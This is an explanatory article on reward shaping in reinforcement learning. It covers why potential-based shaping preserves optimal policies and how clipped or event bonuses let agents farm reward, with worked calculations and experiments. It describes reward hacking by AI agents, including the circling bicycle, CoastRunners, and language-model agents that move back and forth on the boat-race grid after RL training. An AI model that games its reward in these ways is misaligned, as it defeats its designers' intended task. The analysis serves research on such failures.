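# How non-potential shaping rewards create exploits in reinforcement learning

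## What is a shaping reward, and how can it change the task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards so that the program learns sooner. For example, a robot whose task is to put a cup on a table might also earn a little for touching the cup or bringing it closer to the table. Such additions often help, but the behaviour with the highest total reward may no longer be the one the designer intended. The robot might earn more by tapping the cup all day than by moving it. A theorem from 1999 identifies the one form of added reward that is safe in every environment.

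### A corridor with a goal at the end

Suppose a corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with a goal in cell 5. The learner, or agent, starts in cell 0. At each time step it is in some state, which here is the number of its cell, and takes an action, left or right. If it steps into an end wall, it stays where it is. An episode is one attempt at the task and ends when the agent enters cell 5. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin".

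Entering the goal pays 1 and every other step pays 0. To compare policies one needs a single number per episode, the return, which adds up the rewards and gives later ones less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal earns a return of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, because its only reward comes on the fifth step. An agent that steps back once on the way needs seven steps and earns 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and in this corridor the optimal policy is to go right in every cell.

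### Why designers add rewards

Every reward is 0 until the agent first enters cell 5, so until then the agent can't learn from its rewards whether to step right or left. If it chooses by coin toss at every step, it needs 30 steps on average to reach the goal, which is tolerable. But the average for a goal n cells away is n(n + 1), so a goal 100 cells away takes about 10,000 steps on average.

Rewards are far harder to find in environments where a mistake ends the attempt. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes a chain of states where one wrong move ends the episode and only the last state pays. The expected number of episodes before the first reward grows exponentially with the length of the chain. An agent choosing at random between two actions needs about a million attempts, on average, to make 20 correct moves in a row. When rewards are rare, an agent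 may also settle into familiar behaviour that earns nothing and never reach the states that lead to reward, according to *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Agents can sometimes learn well from rare rewards. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents in two small grid worlds that gave a reward only at the goal. In one, a wall with one gap blocked the way, and the trained agents reached the goal in practically every episode. In the other, a strip of lava replaced the wall, and they reached the goal in 76% of episodes. Most of the failures were episodes that ran out of time, and 88% of those ended on the near side of the lava because the agents had not found the gap.

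Animal trainers face the same difficulty. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) describe training a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, later only for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Constantly adjusting the reward like this may not be practical with a robot or a program, so designers often specify the extra reward in advance and add it to the score.

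The base reward, R, defines the task. The shaping reward, F, is meant to make learning easier, and the sum, R + F, is called the shaped reward. The agent trains on R + F, but its performance is measured by R alone, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers have answered the question of whether a solution for R + F is also a solution for R much more fully than the question of whether R + F is easier to learn from.

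### Potential-based shaping

A potential function, Φ, assigns a number to each state, often standing for closeness to the goal. Potential-based shaping pays the agent for the change in that number as it moves from a state s to the next state s′, with the new value discounted:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, let Φ be minus the number of steps left to the goal: −5 in cell 0, −1 in cell 4, 0 at the goal. The first step to the right then pays 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4. Going back from cell 1 to cell 0 pays 0.9 × (−5) + 4 = −0.5. On the straight walk the five shaping rewards have the discounted sum

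1.4 + 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.81 × 1.2 + 0.729 × 1.1 + 0.656 × 1.0 = 5

An agent that takes one step right, one step back, and then goes straight to the goal receives 1.4, −0.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The discounted sum of these seven rewards is also exactly 5.

This is no accident of the numbers. For any path through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ,

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to n − 1

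Each state in the middle of the path enters the sum twice with the same weight, added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. These entries cancel, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. The agent can influence where it finishes but not where it starts, and Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the leftover γⁿΦ(sₙ) can change the best policy when an episode can end in different states. Setting Φ to zero wherever an episode ends prevents this. If the task never ends, the leftover term shrinks to zero by itself, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

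So shaping adds the same 5 to the base reward of every completed episode in the corridor. The total is now 5.656 for the straight walk and 5.531 for the detour, and the difference between them is unchanged. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) point out that, from any given state, shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s), so it preserves the ranking of all policies and not just which one is best.

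A term that adds the same total to every episode can still be useful because of when it gives reward. Suppose Φ in each cell were the best return available from there: 1 in cell 4, 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 2, and so on. Every step to the right would then give a shaped reward of 0, and every step to the left would give a negative one (−0.171 from cell 3). The agent could pick the best action from the next reward, without waiting for the goal. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice designers use a rough guess such as distance.

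In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments with the lava strip, a potential based on the shortest safe path raised the success rate from 76% to 93%, and agents learned faster. A potential based on straight-line distance, which does not account for the lava, brought no detectable gain.

### What Ng, Harada and Russell proved

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that if F has the potential-based form, every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and vice versa. This holds for any environment and any base reward because the shaping rewards form a telescoping sum.

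The other half of the theorem is the converse. If F does not have the potential-based form, there exist an environment and a base reward for which no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R. This wording follows *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection that restates the theorem. The environment need not be the designer's own, so the term may do no damage there.

Suppose the agent in the corridor receives a penalty of 0.2 for every step to the left and no shaping reward for steps to the right. No potential can produce this penalty. Because steps to the right add nothing, Φ would have to be zero in cell 4, then in cell 3, and so on back to the start. With Φ zero everywhere, steps to the left would have no penalty either. The penalty is still harmless, because the optimal policy never goes left.

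If the goal is now in cell 0 and the start is in cell 5, walking to the goal still earns a base return of 0.656, but the five penalties along the way have a discounted sum of 0.819, so the total return is −0.163. Pushing against the right-hand wall forever earns 0, which is the best return any policy can achieve from that starting cell.

A designer who knows which way the corridor runs will not make that mistake, but partial knowledge helps less. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) extends the second half of the theorem to designers who know that certain moves are impossible. For example, a designer may know that the environment is a grid without teleportation but not where its walls are. Potential-based shaping is still the only addition that is safe for every environment consistent with that knowledge and every base reward, as long as different actions could lead to the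 different next states. A designer who knows more about the layout or the base reward may find other safe additions, but has to establish their safety case by case.

Many shaping rewards in use have had no such check. The rewards that a language model wrote for the experiments in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) did not follow the potential-based form, so the paper claims no guarantee for them. The lack of a guarantee does not show that they are harmful.

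### Shaping exploits and other failures

A shaping exploit is behaviour that earns more shaped reward than doing the task, but less base reward. It must therefore gain more in shaping reward than it loses in base reward. Pushing against the wall in the reversed corridor is an exploit because it avoids 0.819 in shaping penalties and forgoes a goal worth 0.656. In the best-known case, a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 rode in circles instead of to its destination. If the shaping is potential-based and the potential is zero at the end, all completed episodes from the same start receive the same total shaping reward, so an exploit has no extra shaping reward to gain.

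However, an agent can neglect its task without having found an exploit. Three different faults can cause the same idling or circling.

In the reversed corridor, the shaped reward has a new optimum. The learning algorithm is working properly, and a better one would find the wall more reliably. Something similar probably happened when Khabibullaev and Dandekar replaced their potential-based term with a bonus that rewarded moving closer to the goal but did not penalize moving away. None of the 20 agents learned the task, and nearly every episode under the agents' final policies contained a loop.

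The base reward R may instead have been wrong from the start. For example, the designer may want a parcel delivered to the far end of the corridor but write R so that it gives a reward of 1 for arriving, with or without the parcel. An agent that leaves the parcel behind still receives the full base reward, and removing F would not make it carry the parcel, so this is not a shaping exploit.

The remaining possibility is a learning trap, in which doing the task is still the best policy under the shaped reward but training settles on a worse one. The 1999 theorem does not rule this out. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns the set of optimal policies, not the speed of learning, and that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

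Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps a running estimate of the return to expect from each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect on these estimates as adding Φ to them before training. The usual rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between the estimates within a state, so the agent's behaviour is the same too. A potential that rises towards the wrong end of the corridor therefore has the same effect as starting with high estimates there, and the agent keeps going to that end until experience lowers them.

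Khabibullaev and Dandekar may have observed a learning trap in the grid world with the wall. They limited the agents' view to five by five cells and used an exact potential-based term built on the shortest path. Three of ten runs never learned the task, and almost all of their training episodes reached the 324-step time limit. All ten runs with the base reward alone learned it. The time limit slightly weakens the theorem's guarantee because an episode can stop where Φ is not zero, but the possible distortion is small. There were few runs, and the planned comparison of learning speed found no statistically significant difference between the two sets (p = 0.22). One possible explanation was that, until the agent reached the goal, the potential gave it a small bonus at every step, even for standing still, and the bonus was larger the further the agent was from the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar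 tested this by shifting the potential so that the bonus became a penalty, but two of ten new runs still failed. They did not identify the cause.

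## Why does paying for approach but not for retreat make agents go in circles?

The circling bicycle comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. The first shaping reward was positive when the agent rode towards the target and zero when it rode away. Designers still write rewards of this form, which is simple enough that we can calculate when it will fail.

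### The bicycle

The agent first learned to balance the bicycle, which needed no shaping. Randløv describes the set-up in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent received the angle of the handlebars, the tilt of the bicycle, and how fast both were changing. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight to one side, with nine possible actions in total. The reward was −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The agent had solved the task once it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, long enough to ride 2.8 km.

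The learning algorithm was Sarsa(λ), which keeps the same kind of estimates as Q-learning. After every step, it compares its estimate for the last action with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next action the agent chose. It then corrects the first estimate by part of the difference. The number λ, here 0.95, controls how far each correction spreads back over earlier actions. When the bicycle falls, the algorithm lowers its estimate for the last turn of the handlebars and, by smaller amounts, its estimates for the turns that led up to it.

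This was slow but it worked. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) reports that the agents fell about 500 times on average before they could balance. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres.

Riding to a target provides much less feedback than balancing, where an agent that does badly soon falls and is penalised. At 2.8 metres per second, the target is six minutes away, and an agent that has only learned to balance has no reason to hold any particular course. Steering can also conflict with balancing. Randløv points out that a bicycle about to fall needs the same sequence of corrections wherever the goal is, and that information about the goal may distract the agent then.

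Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards the target. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's slides on the theorem of Ng and colleagues, the bicycle then kept circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They recognized that their reward function gave the agent reward for circling. They later solved the combined task, and their explanation of the failure already contains a remedy, which is to penalize the agent for driving away.

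### Every lap pays for half its movement

Let Φ be a potential function, such as minus the distance to the target. The reward for approach without a charge for retreat is then

F(s, s′) = max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

This is a clipped bonus: it pays for every increase in potential and replaces every decrease with zero.

Suppose the agent follows a closed path and returns to the state where it began. Add up all the increases in potential along the way and call the sum U. Call the sum of all the decreases D. The potential at the end is the same as at the start, so U = D. The total movement in potential, up and down together, is U + D, which means that U is exactly half of it:

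Σ max(0, Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = ½ Σ |Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)|

Khabibullaev and Dandekar include a proof of this result. The left-hand side is the agent's reward per lap. It is positive for every closed path on which the potential changes, so every such path is a positive reward cycle if it has no other rewards or penalties. Before discounting, the agent earns ten times as much from ten laps as from one.

If a path ends away from its starting state, its clipped bonuses add up to half of the total movement in Φ plus half of the net gain, Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). With both ends fixed, the agent can increase this sum only by moving up and down more. In the corridor where the potential rises by 1 per cell, a straight walk from cell 0 to the goal earns 5 in clipped bonuses, and a walk with one step back earns 6. Potential-based shaping gave both walks the same discounted total.

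Suppose the bicycle agent's bonus was proportional to the number of metres gained. During one lap of a circle with radius r, the distance to a faraway target falls by about 2r and then rises by the same amount. The agent receives the bonus for 2r metres of progress per lap, which is 40 metres for the smallest circles in the experiment and 100 metres for the largest. After 25 small laps or 10 large ones, which take about 19 minutes, it has collected as much as it would on the whole ride to the target, and it can keep circling to collect more.

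In an even smaller example from the slides, four states lie in a row before a goal worth 100 points, the agent loses 1 point per step, and there is no discounting. To encourage the agent, the designer adds 3 points for each step to the right. The agent now gains 1 point each time it steps right and then left, and it can repeat this without limit. In the potential-based version, each step to the left also loses 3 points, so going back and forth loses 2 points, as it did before shaping. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping bugs to rewards that were not potential-based and gave methods for turning a distance into a potential.

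### How large does the bonus have to be?

A positive reward cycle does not always change the best policy, because the agent gives up the goal by circling. In the earlier corridor with cells 0 to 5, entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. This time γ is 0.99, and every step closer to the goal, including the last, earns a bonus b.

An agent in cell 4 can enter the goal and receive 1 + b. Alternatively, it can step back to cell 3 for nothing, return to cell 4 for b, and repeat this for ever. The return from going back and forth is

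γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb / (1 − γ²) ≈ 49.75b

The two options are equally good when 48.75b = 1, so the optimal choice changes at b ≈ 0.0205. A designer could easily consider such a bonus negligible because it is about 2% of the goal reward. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects it five times, for a total of about a tenth of the goal reward.

Above the threshold, the best policy looks successful at first. The agent walks straight to cell 4, because each step on the way earns b, and only then starts going back and forth. Longer laps earn the same average reward per step, but the agent waits longer for it, so discounting makes the shortest lap best.

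A cost for each step makes circling less attractive. If every step costs c, entering the goal is worth 1 + b − c, and going back and forth for ever is worth

γb / (1 − γ²) − c / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the threshold becomes b ≈ 0.0205 + 2.03c, so a step penalty of c = 0.01 roughly doubles it. For several discount factors, the table lists the smallest bonus that changes the optimal policy.

| Discount factor γ | No step cost | Step cost 0.01 | Step cost 0.05 |
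| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.268 | 0.292 | 0.388 |
| 0.95 | 0.114 | 0.136 | 0.223 |
| 0.99 | 0.0205 | 0.0408 | 0.122 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0220 | 0.102 |

For discount factors close to 1, the threshold is approximately 2(1 − γ) + 2c. Each lap takes two steps, so it adds a step penalty of 2c and delays the goal by two steps, which reduces the value of a goal worth 1 by about 2(1 − γ). The bonus has to make up for both losses. A higher γ reduces the loss from delay, and without a step penalty the threshold shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1. Raising γ so that an agent takes a distant goal into account can therefore turn a harmless bonus into a harmful one.

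The threshold applies to the bonus per step, not to the total over the walk. Suppose a designer scales the bonus so that a straight walk to the goal always collects 1 in total. If the goal is 10 steps away, each step closer earns 0.1, and with γ = 0.99 and no step cost, the agent's best policy is never to enter the goal. If the goal is 100 steps away, each step closer earns 0.01, and the best policy is to walk to the goal. The same formula can therefore work in a large environment and fail in a small one.

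Subtracting b from the reward for each step back solves the problem in this corridor for any b. A lap from cell 4 then begins with −b and ends one step later with +b, which is slightly discounted, so the agent loses reward by going back. Designers have also limited how often a location can give a reward. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), agents near the goal received an early reward only once per location and only while getting closer.

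### Why did the bicycle circle around its starting point?

In the corridor, the best exploit happens right next to the goal. The bicycle stayed near its starting point, which the reward alone does not seem to explain.

Riding straight at the target gains one metre for every metre ridden. A circle of radius r gains 2r metres for every 2πr ridden, or about 0.32 metres per metre. Circling can earn more only because it continues after the straight ride would have ended, and discounting reduces the value of those later rewards. If the bonus was proportional to the metres gained and the driving experiment used the discount factor of 0.99 that Randløv gives for balancing, circling at the start would beat riding to the target only with time steps longer than nine seconds, even if reaching the target earned nothing. The steps must have been shorter than that, because an agent that corrected its balance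 only every nine seconds would fall over.

So the circles were probably not the best policy under the shaped reward. More likely, the agent found a way of riding that kept it upright and earned some reward, and training settled there. The missing penalty for riding away would still have mattered, because without it each lap earned a net reward. If riding away had lost as much reward as riding closer earned, a lap would have earned about zero, and any consistent drift towards the target would have been an improvement.

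### A direct test of the clipped bonus

The bicycle experiment did not isolate the effect of clipping. In November 2026, Khabibullaev and Dandekar came much closer by giving agents the same distance information in two forms.

The two grid worlds, one with a wall and one with a strip of lava, both measure nine by nine cells. The agent starts in one corner and the goal is in the opposite one. Each episode has a new map and ends after 324 steps if the agent has neither reached the goal nor died. The base reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / 324), so a quick agent earns almost 1.

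The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that repeatedly makes small changes to a neural network so that actions with better results than expected become more likely. In this comparison, each agent saw an area of seven by seven cells, had no memory of earlier steps, and trained for 3 million steps with γ = 0.99. Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran each reward ten times in each world, with different random seeds. They pre-registered the study, fixing the conditions, measures and statistical tests before the runs so that they could not later choose the measure with the largest effect.

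The potential was the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance, so it rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The agents differed only in whether they received it as potential-based shaping or as a clipped bonus. A run counted as never having learned if its final success rate was below 10%.

| World | Shaping reward | Average final success | Runs that never learned |
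| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall | None | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| Wall | Potential-based | 97% | 0 of 10 |
| Wall | Clipped bonus | 0% | 10 of 10 |
| Lava | None | 76% | 1 of 10 |
| Lava | Potential-based | 61% | 3 of 10 |
| Lava | Clipped bonus | 0% | 10 of 10 |

The main measure was the success rate averaged over training, on a scale from 0 to 1. The clipped bonus lowered it by 0.90 in the wall world (p < 0.001) and by 0.45 in the lava world (p = 0.019), relative to the potential-based version. The wall world comparison is clearer because even the potential-based agents often failed in the lava world.

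The agents were clearly going in circles. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar had them always take the action that their policy rated highest, they returned to an earlier state in 100% of episodes in one world and 99.7% in the other. In an episode that ran out of time, agents with the clipped bonus collected 11.0 to 11.5 in shaping reward, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for agents with the potential-based version. (With discounting, the potential-based rewards would add up to about 1 in every episode. The undiscounted sum is higher because this form of shaping pays a little extra for every step spent away from the goal.)

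These amounts show that circling was an exploit rather than a learning trap, so a better learning algorithm would not have led the agents back to the task. An agent that walks to the goal without ever backing away collects exactly 1 in clipped bonuses and slightly less than 1 in base reward. The circling agents therefore earned more than five times as much as they would have earned by doing the task. PPO maximizes discounted reward, but circling still earns more after discounting. If an agent collects 11 evenly over 324 steps, the discounted sum is about 3.3, while the walk to the goal is still worth less than 2.

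The agents had also found longer laps that earn more than the simplest one, which goes back and forth between two neighbouring cells. In these worlds an agent can only move in the direction it is facing, and turning around takes two actions, so the simplest lap takes six actions. It gains at most 0.118. An episode has room for 54 such laps, worth at most 6.4 in total, and the initial approach can add no more than 1. The agents collected 11, so they must have made longer laps, which spend a smaller share of their actions on turning.

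A step straight towards the goal earned 0.118, well above the threshold for circling. By the same calculation as in the corridor, and ignoring the time limit, an agent next to the goal gets more reward from repeating the two-cell lap than from entering the goal if each step closer earns more than about 0.063. If the map has room for a lap of five cells out and five cells back, the threshold falls to about 0.029.

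In the lava world, agents with the clipped bonus died in 7.7% of episodes during the first 500,000 training steps, compared with 22.5% for agents with the base reward alone. Dying ends the episode and stops the agent from collecting more bonus by circling, so an agent that relies on the bonus has an incentive to avoid lava. Anyone who monitored only the death rate would have concluded that the clipped bonus was an improvement. The potential-based version increased early deaths.

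The experiment does not isolate the effect of clipping, because the two forms also differ in the factor γ and no condition used the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This probably matters little here, because the undiscounted sum of plain differences can never exceed 1 in an episode where Φ starts at −1 and cannot go above 0. A more important limitation is that Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried only one size of bonus. Their result does not show that every clipped bonus prevents learning, and the threshold calculation suggests that with a small enough bonus, completing the task would still have been optimal.

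### A clipped bonus that is too small to exploit

A robot-arm experiment from the same month used a clipped bonus without any such collapse. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to move its tip to a goal while avoiding two pillars it could not sense. At least one pillar always blocked the straight line to the goal, so the arm had to go around. Hao rewarded every reduction in distance to the goal and did not penalize increases, so that the bonus would allow detours.

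Even without clipping, a detour loses the agent almost no reward overall. If the arm moves 5 cm further from the goal, it receives a penalty, but it regains the same amount when it moves back. Clipping removes the penalty and keeps the reward for returning, so the detour now produces a net gain. A better argument for clipping is that the penalty comes immediately and the reward for returning comes later, so an agent early in training may avoid a detour before it has discovered where the detour leads. Hao did not train an agent without clipping, so the experiment cannot show whether clipping helped in this way.

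The coefficients in Hao's set-up determine whether the arm would gain by oscillating. At each step, the arm receives a penalty equal to its distance from the goal in metres, plus a fixed penalty of 0.05. It gains 1 for each metre of progress and 5 on arrival. It can move at most 0.05 m per step, and the episode ends when the tip comes within 0.03 m of the goal or after 100 steps. The remaining terms, which penalize changes in speed, collisions, and positions near or above the pillars, are all zero if the tip moves steadily back and forth in open space.

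The cheapest place to do this with full-length steps is just outside the 0.03 m limit. One lap then consists of two steps:

- Moving out to 0.08 m earns −0.08 − 0.05 = −0.13.
- Moving back to 0.03 m earns −0.03 − 0.05 + 0.05 = −0.03.

The arm loses 0.16 per lap by oscillating, while entering the goal earns about 5. The step cost alone is 0.10 per lap, twice the bonus. Even if Hao had removed both the step cost and the distance penalty, oscillating forever would earn bonuses with a discounted value of about 2.5, half the reward for entering the goal.

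The results fit this calculation. Hao trained 30 agents with the full reward and 30 without the progress bonus. At the pillar size used in training, agents with the full reward reached the goal without a collision in 94.3% of attempts, compared with 93.7% for those without the bonus. Agents that kept the bonus but had no penalty for going near or above the pillars reached the goal in 99% of attempts at the end of training, including attempts with collisions. This figure should have been much lower if the bonus had made agents hover outside the goal. The bonus did no visible harm, but it didn't visibly help either, perhaps because the penalty for distance already guided the agents toward the goal.

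The safety of this reward depends on its coefficients. With everything else unchanged and no time limit, oscillating becomes better than arriving when the progress coefficient rises from 1 to about 6.3. The 100-step limit raises that threshold to about 7.5. If a designer multiplied the coefficient by ten to speed up learning, an arm that had just reached the edge of the goal would do best to stay outside it.

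## How do agents farm bonuses for subgoals, targets and contact?

An agent can farm a clipped distance bonus by moving away from the goal and then back toward it. Many other shaping rewards give a bonus for an event, such as picking up a key, hitting a target or touching a ball. If the agent can undo the event, or the environment resets it, the agent can trigger it again and collect the bonus again.

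### The loop against the finish

In DoorKey, a grid-world task, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal on the other side. Designers often add a bonus for a subgoal such as picking up the key, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* gives +0.2 as an example. But the agent can also drop the key and pick it up again in two actions.

Suppose the agent is facing the key, the goal is worth 1, and the agent needs 20 more actions to reach the goal once it has the key. With γ = 0.99, it can choose between two plans:

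- Finishing earns 0.2 now and 1 after 20 more steps, which is worth 0.2 + 0.99²⁰ ≈ 1.02.
- Picking up and dropping the key for ever earns 0.2 + 0.2γ² + 0.2γ⁴ + … = 0.2 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 10.05.

The second plan is worth about ten times as much. The same comparison works for any event bonus. Let L be the number of steps in the loop, B the discounted sum of all rewards and penalties in one lap, and V the value of finishing from the same state, including any bonuses on the way. Repeating the loop for ever is better than finishing if

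B / (1 − γᴸ) > V

This is the same as B > (1 − γᴸ)V, where the left side is the reward for one more lap and the right side is the value lost by finishing L steps later. In the example, one more lap gains 0.2 and loses about 0.02. After the lap the agent is back where it started, so if one lap was worth making, the next one is too.

The best policy changes when the key bonus exceeds about 0.017. If the goal is 100 actions away instead of 20, the threshold falls to 0.007. In the earlier corridor, the agent circled right next to the goal, so the corridor's length did not affect the threshold. An event bonus can be available far from the goal, where discounting has already reduced the value of finishing and delaying it loses less reward.

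The shortest loop is the natural one to check first, because it repeats a given bonus most often. A longer loop can still yield more reward if it collects several bonuses. If an event resets only after a delay, that delay limits how often the agent can collect its bonus.

### Touching the ball

Ng, Harada and Russell described a soccer-playing agent that David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded for touching the ball. The agent learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, according to the retelling in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). The textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses two states to explain the problem, touching the ball and not touching it. The agent collects the bonus each time it starts touching the ball, so it switches between the two states instead of trying to win.

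A soccer match normally continues after a goal, so the agent chooses between two rates of reward. Suppose it can touch the ball five times a second by vibrating, or score once a minute by playing properly. Scoring is then the better choice only if a goal is worth more than about 300 touches. If the opponents improve and the agent can score only once every ten minutes, a goal has to be worth more than about 3,000 touches. A ratio of goal reward to touch reward that works against one team may therefore fail against another. Parr also uses the soccer case as an example of rewards that are hard to balance.

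*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes their team for the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition but does not mention the vibrating player. In that paper, the rewards for approaching and kicking the ball are too small to compete with scoring. The story therefore rests on the report by Ng and colleagues, but that does not make it unlikely.

### CoastRunners

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course.

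According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing each circle to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

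The agent could do this because the targets reappeared. If each target had given a reward only once, the agent could have collected only three rewards in the lagoon and would have had to move on to find more. A longer delay before the targets reappeared would also have reduced the reward from circling, and with a long enough delay, racing would have yielded more.

OpenAI presents the score as the game's own, which its researchers had assumed would reflect how well the agent raced. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article, instead calls the points for targets a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

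The two descriptions imply different faults. If the score was the base reward, the base reward was wrong, and there was no added term to remove. If the base reward was for finishing the race and the points were there to help, circling was a shaping exploit. The first description fits the training better, because OpenAI's first-hand account mentions no separate reward for finishing. The second fits the targets' purpose in the game, which was probably to draw players along the course.

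### The boat race gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned CoastRunners into a task small enough to work out by hand. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall. The four corner cells are empty, and each of the four cells between them has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 on every step. An episode lasts 100 steps. A separate performance measure, which the agent does not see, is the amount of clockwise movement minus counter-clockwise movement.

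The agent can sail around the track, or it can step from a corner onto an arrow, step back, and repeat.

| Behaviour | Steps per loop | Arrow rewards | Step costs | Total | Reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sailing a lap | 8 | 12 | −8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Moving back and forth | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Over 100 steps, moving back and forth and completing laps both earn 50. Discounting does not give the agent a reason to prefer laps either, because from a corner both behaviours produce the same sequence of rewards (+2, −1, +2, −1 and so on). Strictly speaking, moving back and forth is not a shaping exploit, because it earns only as much visible reward as doing the task.

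An agent trained on the arrow rewards easily discovers the shorter, back-and-forth loop by itself. To get ten agents that sailed properly, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) therefore trained them with PPO on the true score.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the boat race to language models as a grid of text characters. The prompts listed the moves but did not explain the rewards or the aim. In a 50-step episode, either behaviour can earn at most 25 in visible reward. The table compares the models' results with the ideal case of each behaviour. The hidden score in the table appears to count net clockwise steps, so perfect laps would earn 50.

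| Agent | Visible reward | Hidden score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect laps (calculated) | 25 | 50 |
| Perfect back-and-forth movement (calculated) | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, untrained on the task | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained on the task | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, untrained on the task | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, untrained on the task | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, after reinforcement learning | about 22 | near 0 |

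Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed almost perfect laps. In one episode that Çağatan and Zhao describe, GPT-5-mini got stuck moving between two cells after step 36 and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. But its average visible reward was far below 25, so it was not exploiting the reward very effectively. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, which suggests that part of its problem was that it didn't know the task.

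The trained models are better evidence of farming. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using an algorithm that makes several attempts from the same start and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All four scored near the minimum before training and moved back and forth on a single arrow afterward, though the researchers stopped the 14B run before it had fully converged because of its cost. Rewarding more varied outputs, a common way to encourage exploration, did not change the outcome.

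Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models never tried sailing laps. They call laps globally optimal, which is true for the hidden score, but moving back and forth earns just as much of the visible reward. Better exploration might have made some models sail laps by chance, but the visible reward would not have reinforced laps over moving back and forth.

Leike and colleagues note that the arrow reward is not potential-based. However, a potential that depends only on the boat's position would not solve this task by itself, because without discounting, its rewards would sum to zero over a full lap as well as over a step back and forth. The task needs a reward that distinguishes a lap from a return by the same route. For example, the agent could lose 3 whenever it backs off an arrow. Moving back and forth would then earn an average of -1 per step, and a clockwise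 lap would still earn 4.

### A bonus for every forward step

Agents can farm a bonus for ordinary movement, which a designer may not expect. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes an LLM-written reward that gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step in DoorKey on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high total reward but completing the task in only about 5% of episodes. An automatic check could flag this combination.

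The bonus is small next to a goal worth about 1, but the agent can collect it on most steps. The agents in this experiment used γ = 0.99, so an agent that could step forward every time would earn 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. A room is too small for that, so the agent has to spend some actions turning. If it loops forever through a two-by-three block of cells, each lap takes six forward steps and four turns, and the bonuses are worth about 1.2 in total.

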